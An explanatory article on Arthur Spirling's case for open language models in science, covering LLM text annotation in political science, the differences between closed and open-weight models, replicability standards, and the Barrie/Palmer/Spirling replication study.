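# Arthur Spirling's case for open AI models in science

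## Who Arthur Spirling is and what "open" means

Arthur Spirling is a political scientist at Princeton University who specialises in political methodology, the part of the discipline that deals with statistics and measurement. Since 2023 he has argued that researchers should build and use open language models, because closed ones undermine transparency and reproducibility. A language model is a program that predicts text from the text before it, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. His argument is specifically about science, and what a researcher must have before a colleague can check a result from such a program.

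### Spirling's work and posts

Spirling took two degrees at the London School of Economics and moved to the University of Rochester in 2003, drawn by its reputation in game theory. In a 2015 profile by the NYU Center for Data Science, he said that he had turned to measurement there instead, which he described as "measuring things that we might care about intuitively" but have not defined well. His example was power. People commonly call one country more powerful than another, and he wanted to define more formally what that means.

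He finished his doctorate in 2008 and taught at Harvard until 2015, according to Columbia University's short biography, *Arthur Spirling*. He then moved to New York University, where he became deputy director of the Center for Data Science. Much of his research treats political documents as data. When he won an Emerging Scholar Award in 2018, the Society for Political Methodology (2018) called him a leader in the "text as data" subfield and credited him with co-developing two software packages, one for parliamentary data and one for preparing texts for analysis. He had also compiled a dataset on the UK Parliament that covers 100 years of votes, speeches, election results and careers. He therefore had long experience making tools and data for text research before he turned to language models.

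Princeton University's *Board approves seven faculty appointments* (2023) gives 1 July 2023 as the start of his Princeton appointment, so he was still at New York University when he published his argument in *Nature* that April. In September 2026 Princeton set up a new academic unit, Data and Intelligent Systems, with Spirling and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths as co-directors. The unit supports research that develops AI or applies it in other fields, so Spirling helps to promote the use of AI in science even though he objects to a particular way of using it. In Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026), he spoke of responding "quickly but thoughtfully to the coming revolution in research".

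### How social scientists use language models

A common use is annotation, in which people or a model label texts so that researchers can analyse them statistically. People used to do nearly all of this by hand, which is slow and expensive. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, see the models as a way for scholars anywhere to do sophisticated work without massive resources.

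In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, for example, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) studied what European parliaments spend their time on. They drew 1,200 speeches from each of 29 parliamentary collections, 34,800 in all, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o model assign each speech to one of 21 policy topics, such as health or foreign trade, or to "other". The labelling cost about $100. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels, plus a few hundred more for a rare topic, and ran it on 8 million speeches.

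To see whether GPT-4o was good enough, three people labelled about 400 Croatian speeches by hand. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The people's agreement with one another ranged from 0.59 to 0.68, and their agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 0.60 to 0.64, so the model was about as reliable as a human coder. The human coders also disagreed with one another a good deal.

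Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain what happens inside the model when it produces a label. The model converts the prompt (the instructions plus the speech) into a list of numbers, **h**. For every token *i* that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one, it holds another list of learned numbers, **w**ᵢ. It combines the two into a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

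P(next token = *i* | prompt) = exp(**w**ᵢ · **h**) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ · **h**)

If the prompt ends by asking for a topic, the probable next tokens spell out a topic's name, which the researcher records as the label. The learned numbers, called the model's weights, include every **w**ᵢ and the far larger set used to compute **h**. Anyone who has the weights can recalculate the probabilities. But most systems then choose the next token partly at random, according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same speech can produce different labels.

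Researchers usually produce the labels to use them in further analysis. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that in most countries women in parliament spoke proportionally more than men about health, education and social welfare. To go beyond this description and test whether the difference persists among members of the same party in the same country, a researcher would run a regression, a statistical procedure that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The outcome would be whether a speech is labelled "health", and the factors would be the speaker's gender, party and country.

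Jensen, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming Across the Aisle*, carried the analysis through to a regression, with blame instead of topic as the label. They trained a small model to identify sentences that blame somebody, applied it to 4.9 million sentences spoken in the Danish Parliament between 1997 and 2026, and counted the blaming sentences for each party and month. They then regressed those counts on time, the party's ideology and whether it was in government. For left-wing parties, the coefficient on being in government was −0.478 on a logarithmic scale, or about 38 percent fewer blaming sentences than in opposition. For right-wing parties, the drop was about 31 percent.

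These percentages depend on the accuracy of the labels. The Danish model found blame too often, though Jensen and colleagues point out that the comparison between parties still holds if the excess is spread evenly. If the model mislabelled ordinary opposition rhetoric as blame more often than it mislabelled ministers' speeches, part of the 38 percent would come from labelling errors. Fang and colleagues warn that such errors can bias a regression even when the model's overall accuracy looks high. The economics paper *Large Language Models* recommends combining the model's labels with a small validation sample to correct the estimates. This correction makes the estimates more trustworthy, but another researcher who wants to regenerate the labels still needs the model.

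### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed, or proprietary, model is one that people can use only through its owner's interface, while the owner withholds the weights and training data. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, a researcher sends text and gets text back. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, stress that the reply may not come from the language model alone, since providers often add hidden instructions, filters or web search. An outsider can inspect the replies and save them with the prompt and date, but cannot save the model and can rerun it only if OpenAI keeps it available.

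Even a model's name may not identify exactly which model a researcher used. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, note that OpenAI offers several versions of GPT-5.5 and silently updates those with "latest" in their names. Companies also retire old versions. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a published study that compared two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Neither version is available now, so nobody can repeat the study.

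An open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma 4, is one whose weights anybody can download and run, whether or not the training data are public. An outsider can examine the weights, see the probability the model gives every possible next token, keep a copy and run the same version years later. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera estimate that renting a suitable processor costs roughly $0.50 to $1.50 an hour for the tasks they tested. They ran Gemma 4 three times on one task, labelling political advertisements, and scored each run against human labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores, 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, were mediocre but almost identical.

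Even when researchers download a model's weights, differences in hardware and software can change its output, so Michaelov and colleagues advise reporting both. Without access to the training data, outsiders also cannot tell whether it included the texts the model was supposed to judge.

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. One example is Olmo 3, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, which has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (learned numbers). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that also includes copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training. Outsiders can do everything with Olmo 3 that they can do with Gemma 4, and can also search the training data for a particular speech or repeat part of the training with some of the data changed. In principle, they can repeat all of the training if they can pay for the computing.

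"Open source" blurs this distinction, because people use it for both kinds of open model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) discusses "open-washing", in which a developer gets the reputational or legal benefit of calling a model open while withholding what would make it fully open. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for testing what a model does and comparing it with others. Researchers sometimes also need the data or the training code to explain what a model does from its internal workings. Open weights are mostly enough for someone who labels speeches.

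The speech project used more than one kind of model. The first half of the work used GPT-4o, so researchers can rerun it only if OpenAI still offers the same version. Anyone can rerun the second half, because Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues published their small model and the labelled speeches they trained it on.

### Replicability, reproducibility and robustness

Replicability means that the same data, code and model give the same reported results. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera take this definition from a 2024 paper that Spirling wrote with Christopher Barrie and Alexis Palmer. For the speeches, a replication would run the same 34,800 texts through the same version of GPT-4o with the same prompt.

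Political scientists have traditionally expected a replication to produce identical numbers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think this is the wrong test for programs that choose words partly at random. They would count a replication as successful if its results fall within a margin fixed in advance, for instance two standard deviations of the original average. The three Gemma scores pass this test, though under the older standard they are three different results. Even the looser standard requires access to the original model, because researchers have to run it again.

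Robustness means that the same data give similar findings under different reasonable choices of model or prompt. A finding can be replicable without being robust. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared how six models labeled tweets by American legislators as civil or uncivil. For 46.1 percent of the tweets, at least one model was wrong. Across their three datasets, switching the source of the labels could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient, so that a factor that seemed to raise the outcome now seemed to lower it. A researcher who had saved one open-weight model could replicate such a finding for decades without learning that another model would give the opposite result.

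Reproducibility has the least fixed meaning of these words. In arguments about open models, it usually has the broad sense that other researchers can check a result by repeating the work. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also give it a narrow technical sense, in which the same model produces similar findings on new data. Some disciplines swap the meanings of replicability and reproducibility, as the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine did in a 2019 report. By that report's definitions, rerunning the same code on the same data tests reproducibility.

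### The choice in spring 2023

When Spirling made his case, a researcher who wanted to use a large language model had roughly two options. One was to use OpenAI's closed products, which were more capable and needed no hardware beyond a laptop. ChatGPT was a few months old, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

The other was a short list of models with available weights. The company Hugging Face had built BLOOM with more than 1,000 volunteer researchers and some money from the French government. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had made OPT-175B and the first LLaMA. It at first gave LLaMA to researchers case by case, and then the full model appeared online. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, an independent account of Spirling's argument, says that relying on this sort of corporate benevolence is unstable in the long run. Ai2 announced the project that led to Olmo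 3 only later, in May 2023, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open search systems.

That list is now out of date. By late 2026 Timoneda and Vallejo Vera were recommending Gemma 4, Llama 4 and Mistral as strong open-weight models for annotation, with a closed model as an option for researchers who have money left over. There are also more fully open models, including the 16-billion-parameter system in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and the five small ones that Ai2 presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026.

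## The argument from transparency and reproducibility

Spirling's answer to the choice that researchers faced in spring 2023 was that they should work together to build open language models. ChemistryViews, in its independent account, reports a case that comes down to four premises:

1. The companies behind closed models do not disclose them, so nobody outside can inspect or verify them.
2. A company can change its training data or its business model at any time.
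3. Outsiders do not know which documents a model learned from.
4. Science should not depend on a corporation's favour, and it does so even when the corporation gives a model away, as Meta did with LLaMA.

According to the same account, he argued that this threatens the reproducibility of results and progress on research ethics. Open models generally have less funding than commercial ones, so he called for academics to pool resources and expertise across countries. He also saw a need for codes of conduct and regulation, though he expected them to take time and be clumsy at first, in a field where a model can become obsolete within months.

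Spirling's concerns do not all need the same remedy. Google cannot alter a copy of Gemma 4 that a researcher has already downloaded, so a free download is enough for someone who only wants to repeat results. But Google still decides whether to release another Gemma. The case for scientists building models themselves therefore has to rest on concerns about future supply or training texts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe Spirling as an advocate of open-weight models, which are the cheaper remedy. In the ChemistryViews account, he goes further and asks for models that are transparent and independent of companies.

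### A burden of justification

In a two-page paper in *Nature Computational Science*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) turned the argument into a rule for authors, which they stated in the title: *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*.

Requiring researchers to justify using a closed model is weaker than banning closed models. A ban would stop a study of whether conversations with ChatGPT change people's political opinions. Under the rule, the study could go ahead if the researcher wrote a sentence explaining that it is about ChatGPT. A colleague who labels speeches with GPT-5.5 because the account was already set up would need a better reason or a different model. The rule makes authors argue for their choice of a closed model, whereas without it a referee who dislikes the choice must argue against it.

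Such a rule is only as strict as the worst excuse a referee will accept. Many authors could offer the excuse that they used the most accurate model. Michaelov and colleagues reject it when it rests on reported performance alone, because they think published comparisons between closed and open models are unreliable. But a researcher could still use it if she had tested both kinds of model on a few hundred hand-labelled speeches of her own and found that the closed one did better.

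### Which research needs an open model

Michaelov and colleagues analysed when using a closed model is a problem, and knew of no earlier work that had done so directly. Their paper is the most useful check on Spirling's premises because it divides the general complaint about secrecy into three problems that arise only in some kinds of research.

The premise that owners can change their models is about the versioning problem, which arises when owners silently update or retire a model. Readers can learn about a model from past results only if the model stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues give an example in which performance on a test of whether a number is prime varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Contributors to *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* found while revising a paper that they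 could not reproduce their own initial results. They thought that changes by the provider were the likely cause, but the model was closed, so they had no old copy to test. Open weights solve this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy, since developers can withdraw or update downloadable models too.

The lack of inspection also creates a credit assignment problem, because an outsider who sees a good answer cannot tell what produced it. For example, language models do better at arithmetic when their developers connect them to a calculator, so a closed product that improves at sums may contain a better model or just a calculator. Providers also generally do not state how their systems choose each word from the model's probabilities, which strongly affects the text. With open weights, a researcher can run the model by itself and choose the method.

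For annotation, this matters less than versioning. A political scientist who wants accurate labels does not need to know which component produced them, as long as the whole product stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that if providers fixed the versioning problem, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete commercial products, though without learning why one does better than another.

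Lack of inspection also causes the information restriction problem. A closed model typically returns only text, but much of what researchers want to know is in the probabilities behind the text. One test presents a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether the model gives "leaves", which is odd but would work, a higher probability than "water", which would not. The model may never write either word, so researchers cannot tell from its text. Asking the model for its probabilities does not help, because it has no direct access to them. Someone using a model to label speeches could also use these probabilities to separate speeches that only narrowly count as "health" from those where "health" gets nearly all the probability, and send the narrow cases to a human coder.

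Michaelov and colleagues match these problems to research goals:

| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves or performs | Only in principle, if versions stay fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if outsiders can also separate the model from the rest of the product | Yes |
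| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if the provider also gives out more than text | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, since the work may need training data or code |

They judge that the conditions in the middle rows do not hold at present, so closed models are generally unsuitable for those goals.

In the cases where a closed model suffices, nobody needs the model again afterwards. If a closed model helps to write a mathematical proof, other mathematicians check the proof. If it does a task well once, that shows such a system can exist, and its score can serve as a rough upper target for open models, much as translation researchers have used Google Translate. Michaelov and colleagues also make an exception for studies of how AI products affect people. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial systems, so researchers studying the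 social effects or harms of those systems should generally examine the ones in use and say explicitly that they are doing so.

The framework is harder to apply to annotation, because it is about research that draws conclusions about models, whereas someone who labels parliamentary speeches wants to draw conclusions about parliaments. Saved labels remain available even if the model does not. Other researchers can rerun the regression on them and check a few hundred by hand, so a published set of labels is a little like a solution that someone can verify. This somewhat weakens the argument from reproducibility, but a colleague still needs the original model to apply the same measure to next year's speeches or to find out whether a small change in the prompt would have altered the labels.

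Michaelov and colleagues would like providers to let users specify an exact model version, to keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and to give assurances that they will do both. They knew of no provider that did all of this. A provider could also host a language model without the surrounding product, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, and return probabilities for words the researcher chooses. These measures would address much of the complaint about reproducibility, but a company could later withdraw any of them, so the premise about corporate goodwill would still stand.

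### What open weights leave out

A researcher who runs Gemma 4 on a university computer can repeat her results without knowing whose writing the model was trained on, or whether those people agreed to it. So under the premise about training texts, an open-weight model without its training data is no better than a closed one.

Secret training data can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes this risk for psychologists who use a model to estimate how much of human language ability word statistics alone could explain. If the test items were in the training data, that may be why the model does well. The psychologists would then overestimate how much word statistics can explain, and might miss evidence that people rely on something else. The paper raises this problem about closed models, but it applies to any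 model whose training data are secret.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) therefore warns against equating open weights with open science, and says that a rise in scientists' use of open-weight models would not by itself show a move towards open science. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's advice illustrates the difference. They cite Spirling when they tell researchers to prioritise open-weight models, but they do not recommend Ai2's OLMo, the only notable family they count as fully transparent about its training. Michaelov and colleagues also list Pythia and SmolLM as models with open data and training code. Anyone who accepts the premise about training texts should choose from that longer list.

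Open weights do remove one ethical concern. Social scientists often handle interview transcripts, voter records and survey answers, which they have to send to a company if they use a closed model. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) recommends open models mainly for this reason, since a researcher can run them on a secure machine. It notes that people commonly opt out of letting the company train on their data. The company still receives the data, though, and OpenAI keeps even deleted prompts for 30 days, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. This concern is about the people whose texts a researcher studies and is separate from the question of whose texts trained the model.

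### Norms for authors and reviewers

Other researchers proposed rules for closed models before Palmer, Smith and Spirling published theirs. As Willison reported in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, proposed that a model should not be a required baseline unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. A baseline is an existing system that a paper compares its own against. Under her rule, reviewers could not insist on a comparison with GPT-4, but authors could still choose to make one. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for computational linguistics conferences, likewise tells reviewers not to ask for closed baselines. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on closed models.

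Support for open models has since spread across several disciplines. *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) discusses the merits and limits of closed models for social science. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, the sociologists Dustin Stoltz and Marshall Taylor and the computer scientist Sanuj Kumar advise colleagues to start with small, open models, but say that researchers must still validate their measurements, however open the model. The linguist Will Styler calls work on a model that the researcher does not control "vibe science". According to the European Open Source AI Index, research on proprietary models through a company's interface has only a limited role.

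In psychology, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to prioritise open models and standardise what they report. Its four authors also led a workshop at a social psychology meeting that February. The workshop announcement, SPSP's *Ethical and Reproducible use of Large Language Models for Data Analysis* (2026), describes psychology as lagging behind other social sciences and cites work suggesting that the risks of commercial models foreshadow a second reproducibility crisis. The group partly overlaps with Spirling's circle. Alexis Palmer co-wrote the 2024 rule with him, and two of the other authors work at Princeton. No one on Ollion's team co-wrote the 2024 paper, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* shares no author with it, so their agreement is stronger support for his case.

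Michaelov and colleagues turn the demand for justification into a checklist that editors could require. Authors first say whether their main claims depend on how a model behaves in general. If so, they say whether they have clearly identified the system, whether it is stable and whether others can access it. They must also show that they had enough information about the model to support the claim. An author who used an unstable system needs a strong justification in the paper, for instance that the study is about how people use that product. Reviewers would have valid grounds to reject a paper that does not address these points.

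The journal *Patterns* has adopted something close to this. In *Don't black box your research*, its editors Alvarado and Hufton (2026) say they strongly prefer studies that use open-source models or, at minimum, studies with results replicated on at least one open-weight model. They are more flexible about research on the social effects of AI, where repeating the work with an open model may be impossible or may answer a different question. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement. Authors who use a closed model would add at least one open baseline, those who use an open model would document the exact version and software, and reviewers would judge the two kinds of study by different criteria.

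Repeating the analysis with an open model is better than a written justification for using a closed one, because it shows readers whether the finding depends on the model. If the finding holds, it matters much less that the closed model will one day be unavailable.

Alvarado and Hufton also borrow a distinction from a tutorial by Dunn and colleagues, who separate models "on" the data path from models "off" it. A model is on the path when the data pass through it, as when it classifies texts. It is off the path when it makes something that researchers then use, such as code, in which case they may only need to check the code carefully and archive it. The study of European parliaments falls between the two, because GPT-4o only labelled the training texts for the small model that the researchers published. A rule based only on whether a study used a closed model would treat this study like one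 that sent all 8 million speeches to OpenAI.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, emphasise instead validating a model's output for the task at hand. When one model fails, they suggest trying others of different sizes and families and selecting the best performer, with no preference for open ones. They ask authors to report the model, the date, the means of access, the settings and the full prompt, and they leave replication and transparency for a separate discussion. Such reporting takes little effort and every study should include it, but it does not let anyone rerun a model that the owner has retired. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a version and a date mostly help readers know when *not* to assume the same behaviour.

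Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who agree with Spirling about open weights, object that critics often hold language models to a standard that older methods rarely meet. Different coders disagreed over the Croatian speeches, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think that even a single coder, returning after a year, would probably label some texts differently. They cite an audit of ten widely used test datasets for machine learning, many of them labelled by people, which found errors in at least 3.3 percent of the labels on average. Their objection is fair when critics demand identical output from a language model. It is weaker against a demand for access, because a sceptic can give new coders the old instructions but cannot rerun a model that its owner has withdrawn. Spirling's replication study with Barrie and Palmer measured how the variation in models compares with the variation in people.

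In *Purity Tests for Academic Research Are Dirty*, the political scientist Miles Williams complains about colleagues who insist that everyone should use language models and others who insist that nobody should. He hopes for a time when researchers can "stop justifying their practices". He is not writing about open and closed models; his examples are mostly writing code and prose, and he uses Claude himself to annotate his code and proofread his work. But he also says that the final product is what matters, and he assumes that both camps want it to be replicable. By that test, researchers do not need to justify using Claude to correct punctuation, since readers have the finished text, but they do need to justify getting their data from a closed model, because the choice of model affects whether anyone can replicate the product.

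## The replication study and the role of Llama

Spirling, Christopher Barrie and Alexis Palmer measured how much a language model's labels change when somebody repeats the work. Barrie is a sociologist at New York University, and Palmer received her doctorate there in 2024. Their working paper, *Replication for Language Models* (2024), combines a framework for thinking about replication with an experiment. In the abstract, which Palmer posts on her *Research* page, they write that there had been almost no systematic research into the reproducibility of work that uses these models.

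### Exact results and dependence on one system

For any way of labelling texts, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling ask whether another researcher can regenerate the result exactly and whether the replication depends on access to one particular model or system. They call a replication fragile if it depends on such access.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who discuss the paper at length, describe the strengths and weaknesses of two older methods. Under the traditional standard in political science, which they trace to a 1995 article by King, researchers share their data and code so that others can reproduce the numbers exactly. This is fragile because the replicator needs the same computing environment as the original researcher. In a crowdsourcing method that Benoit and other political scientists published in 2016, many online workers label the texts and the researchers combine their answers. Nobody can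 recruit the identical workers twice, so replicators cannot reproduce the exact labels. But the combined answers from different workers on different platforms come close to expert judgement, so the result does not depend on any particular crowd.

A closed language model's output varies from run to run, and its owner can update or withdraw the model, so a result may depend on a tool that no longer exists.

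Timoneda and Vallejo Vera rename the second question "robustness" and say it captures the same idea as fragility. The two questions can have different answers, though, because a finding from a model that anybody can download may still disappear when somebody tries another model.

### Six months of repeated labelling

Researchers usually test a model for annotation by comparing its labels with human labels once and reporting the accuracy, which cannot show whether the model would perform the same next month. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling therefore gave the same tasks to crowdworkers and language models repeatedly over six months, a design they call rolling iterated replication. This let them measure how accurate each was and how much the results varied between rounds.

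The models matched or beat the crowdworkers on accuracy. But the authors call the variance in the models' performance "unexpectedly and unacceptably high", and in many cases they could not rerun the language model work at all.

According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the study looked for variation in three ways. The researchers reran the same labelling tasks with the same model over several months, repeated one task many times and averaged the output, and ran the same task on different models and versions. All three showed substantial variation, and the variation within a single model was large enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance.

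When a closed model gives different labels in January and June, its owner may have changed it in between. Variation across the many repeated runs of one task suggests that random word choice also contributes to the differences. A company could prevent such changes by freezing its versions, but the randomness would remain.

An accurate model can still cause problems for researchers if its labels vary between runs. Suppose a researcher finds that women in some parliament speak about health more than men, by a margin just large enough to be statistically significant. A colleague repeats the labelling with the same model, and a few dozen labels change. Overall accuracy hardly changes, but the difference is no longer significant, so the colleague has no finding to publish.

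How much variance is unacceptable depends on what the labels are for. In a study that counts topics across 8 million speeches, random changes in labels mostly cancel out. They matter far more in a dataset of a few hundred texts, or when the researcher is counting something rare.

### The Llama exception

A version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, was the exception. The authors had installed it on their own equipment, and it varied less from run to run than the human coders did.

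A local copy has two advantages here. Its weights stay the same unless the researcher replaces them, and the researcher controls how the program turns probabilities into words. The main control is a setting called temperature, *T*. If *s*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, then:

P(next token = *i* | prompt) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model has only two possible labels, and scores "health" 2 and "welfare" 1. At a temperature of 1, it outputs "health" 73 percent of the time, so repeated runs will often produce different labels. At 0.1, it outputs "health" more than 99.99 percent of the time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that models are especially consistent at temperatures close to zero. Some closed products offer the same setting, but researchers have little control over the software and hardware that run them.

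Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree with most of the study's diagnosis but object to its framing. They argue that if a language model can vary less than people do, the instability may be less a problem with language models in general than with proprietary ones. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling highlight the Llama result themselves and recommend open-weight models as the closest available option to replication, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

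I think the objection is right as far as it goes, but it rests on one installation of one model.

A single case can show that a language model need not vary more than people do, but not that open-weight models are generally more consistent. Nor can it separate the effect of open weights from that of running the model locally. A researcher who sends texts to a commercial service that hosts Llama is using an open-weight model, but a company controls the software and settings. The near-identical Gemma 4 scores are a second example of consistency. Together, the two cases support the fairly specific advice to keep a copy of the model and run it oneself.

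Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also think the comparison with people was uneven. The study measured variation across several models but human variation within only one pool of crowdworkers, and one pool will vary less than a set of distinct models. A fair test would compare several models with several pools. They raise the open question of whether the human results would look as stable if researchers repeated the task each month with three new research assistants, or with assistants they had trained themselves instead of people working only from written instructions.

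This is a good reason to doubt that people are robust in a way that models are not. It is a weaker objection to the comparison of repeated runs, where the study could compare one model with one pool of crowdworkers. Llama did better than the crowdworkers on that comparison and the other models did worse, and both findings hold despite the objection.

Choosing an open-weight model leaves a researcher with many other choices. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) note that most evaluations test a single model or configuration, and that researchers have hardly explored how the model, its size, the learning approach and the prompt style interact. They examine these interactions using six open-weight models and four political science annotation tasks, all on the same hardware. A researcher who archives one good open model still has to check whether a finding holds under other reasonable settings.

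Labels can also vary with the wording of the prompt. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that the replication study discusses prompt stability without explicitly testing it. Barrie co-wrote a separate paper that does test it, *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024). Its method treats each run, or each rewording of the prompt, like another human coder and calculates how well these coders agree. Across six datasets and twelve outcomes, even minor, realistic rewordings could make the labels unstable. So a local copy of Llama might return the same labels every time for one prompt but noticeably different labels for a paraphrase.

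### A range of results instead of an exact match

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's looser standard for replication is based on the idea that each run of a model is one draw from a range of possible runs. The original researcher runs the task several times and reports the average and the spread, and a replication should produce the same distribution of results.

They usually apply this to the F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy that combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the texts the model labelled "health" that really are about health. Recall is the share of the real health texts that the model found. The formula is:

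F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 speeches are about health, and the model labels 120 speeches "health" and is right about 80 of them, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 score is 0.73. A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. Labelling every speech "health" would give perfect recall but very poor precision.

Gemma 4's three scores on the political advertising task were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Their mean is 0.5132 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 0.511 to 0.515. A rerun that scored 0.514 would count as a successful replication, while a score of 0.530 would suggest that the model, the prompt or the software had changed.

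Three runs are too few to apply the method reliably, though they can illustrate it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a margin of two standard deviations should wrongly reject about 5 percent of honest reruns. A margin calculated from only three runs wrongly rejects about 23 percent, because three scores give such poor estimates of the mean and the spread. With 30 runs, the figure falls to about 6 percent. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera set no fixed number of runs and say it should depend on how much uncertainty the researcher observes.

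Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's case for thinking in distributions holds even when the model is not random. RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model that researchers train to sort texts into categories, gives the same answer to the same input every time. But its score depends on which labelled texts the researcher sets aside for testing, and one split can give 0.81 and another 0.90. A researcher could fix one split and let everybody replicate 0.81 exactly, without learning how well the model works. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera instead divide the data into ten parts, test on each part in turn, and do this ten times with new divisions. This produces 100 scores, and another team that does the same should get almost the same mean and spread.

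Under this standard, the more a model varies, the wider its margin and the easier it is for a replication to succeed, so a very erratic model could pass every time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera partly deal with this problem by asking for a narrow band and requiring researchers to report it, but somebody still has to decide how narrow is narrow enough. That is the issue Barrie, Palmer and Spirling raise when they complain about unacceptable variance, and redefining success does not settle it.

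### Stable labels that are wrong

Two runs can have the same F1 score and support opposite conclusions. Suppose women gave 50 of the 100 health speeches and men gave the other 50. In one run the model misses 20 speeches, all by women, so it finds 30 health speeches by women and 50 by men. In another run it misses 20 speeches, all by men. If the false alarms are the same in both runs, the F1 score is 0.73 each time, but the apparent difference between women and men is reversed.

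Real runs will rarely differ so neatly, but the example shows why Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also want researchers to report how many individual labels change between runs and to rerun the regression on each set of labels. A successful replication has to match the original on those measures as well as on the F1 score.

A model can also make the same mistake every time. If Gemma 4 always overlooked health speeches by women, its labels would be stable, but the estimated gender difference would be wrong in every run. More runs would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong estimate. Low variation is therefore a reason to trust that others can repeat the Llama results, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right.

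To remove this bias, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend design-based supervised learning, which corrects the model's labels using a sample labelled by people. In the simplest case, a model labels 12 percent of all speeches "health", and experts label a random sample of 500. If the model labelled 12 percent of that sample "health" and the experts labelled only 10 percent, the researcher subtracts two percentage points from the overall figure. The correction relies on a small sample, so the final estimate is less precise.

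They try to recover some of that precision by using several open-weight models together. A researcher first checks where each model makes mistakes. If all the models fail on the same texts, those texts are probably ambiguous and combining the models will not help, so the researcher should choose the best performer and report the comparison. If the models fail on different texts, one model's correct labels can offset another's errors. This is much more work than saving a copy of Llama, but it also addresses whether the finding depends on the model, which saving a copy does not.

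### Whether Spirling's view changed

According to ChemistryViews' independent account, Spirling in 2023 considered models such as LLaMA and OPT useful but objected to relying on companies' goodwill to provide them. *Evaluation is all you need* (2024), a primer on using open models for annotation, also summarises his article as a call for collaborative development, more funding and academic-led projects. By 2024, he and his co-authors were recommending open-weight models for replication, and a model that Meta had released for free performed best in their own test.

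Spirling may have changed his mind and decided that companies' free models are good enough and that academics no longer need to build their own. He could equally be applying the same view to the models that existed in 2024. Someone who wants scientists to build independent models can still advise a colleague to use Llama in the meantime, since a downloaded copy stays the same whatever Meta does next.

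In another study, Palmer and Spirling (2024) tested whether a language model could argue about politics as well as people can. They collected arguments for and against positions in US politics from crowdworkers and from a model, and had other people judge which were stronger. For four of the prompts they generated 300 arguments to see how many were usable. The judges found the model's arguments at least as convincing as the human ones, but preferred the human ones when they knew who had written what. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) add in their survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, that the model's arguments were generally easier to read and more positive in tone.

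In the first note to their article, Palmer and Spirling cite Spirling's 2023 piece for the reasons why open-source models "may be generally preferable to proprietary efforts", so he still held the general preference in 2024. In the abstract, they describe the model they used only as "an LLM". They cite the papers that introduced OPT and LLaMA, but this does not establish that they used either model. Their choice would be weak evidence in any case, because they describe their findings as "possibility" results, and under Michaelov and colleagues' analysis a closed model is acceptable when the aim is only to show that some system can do a task.

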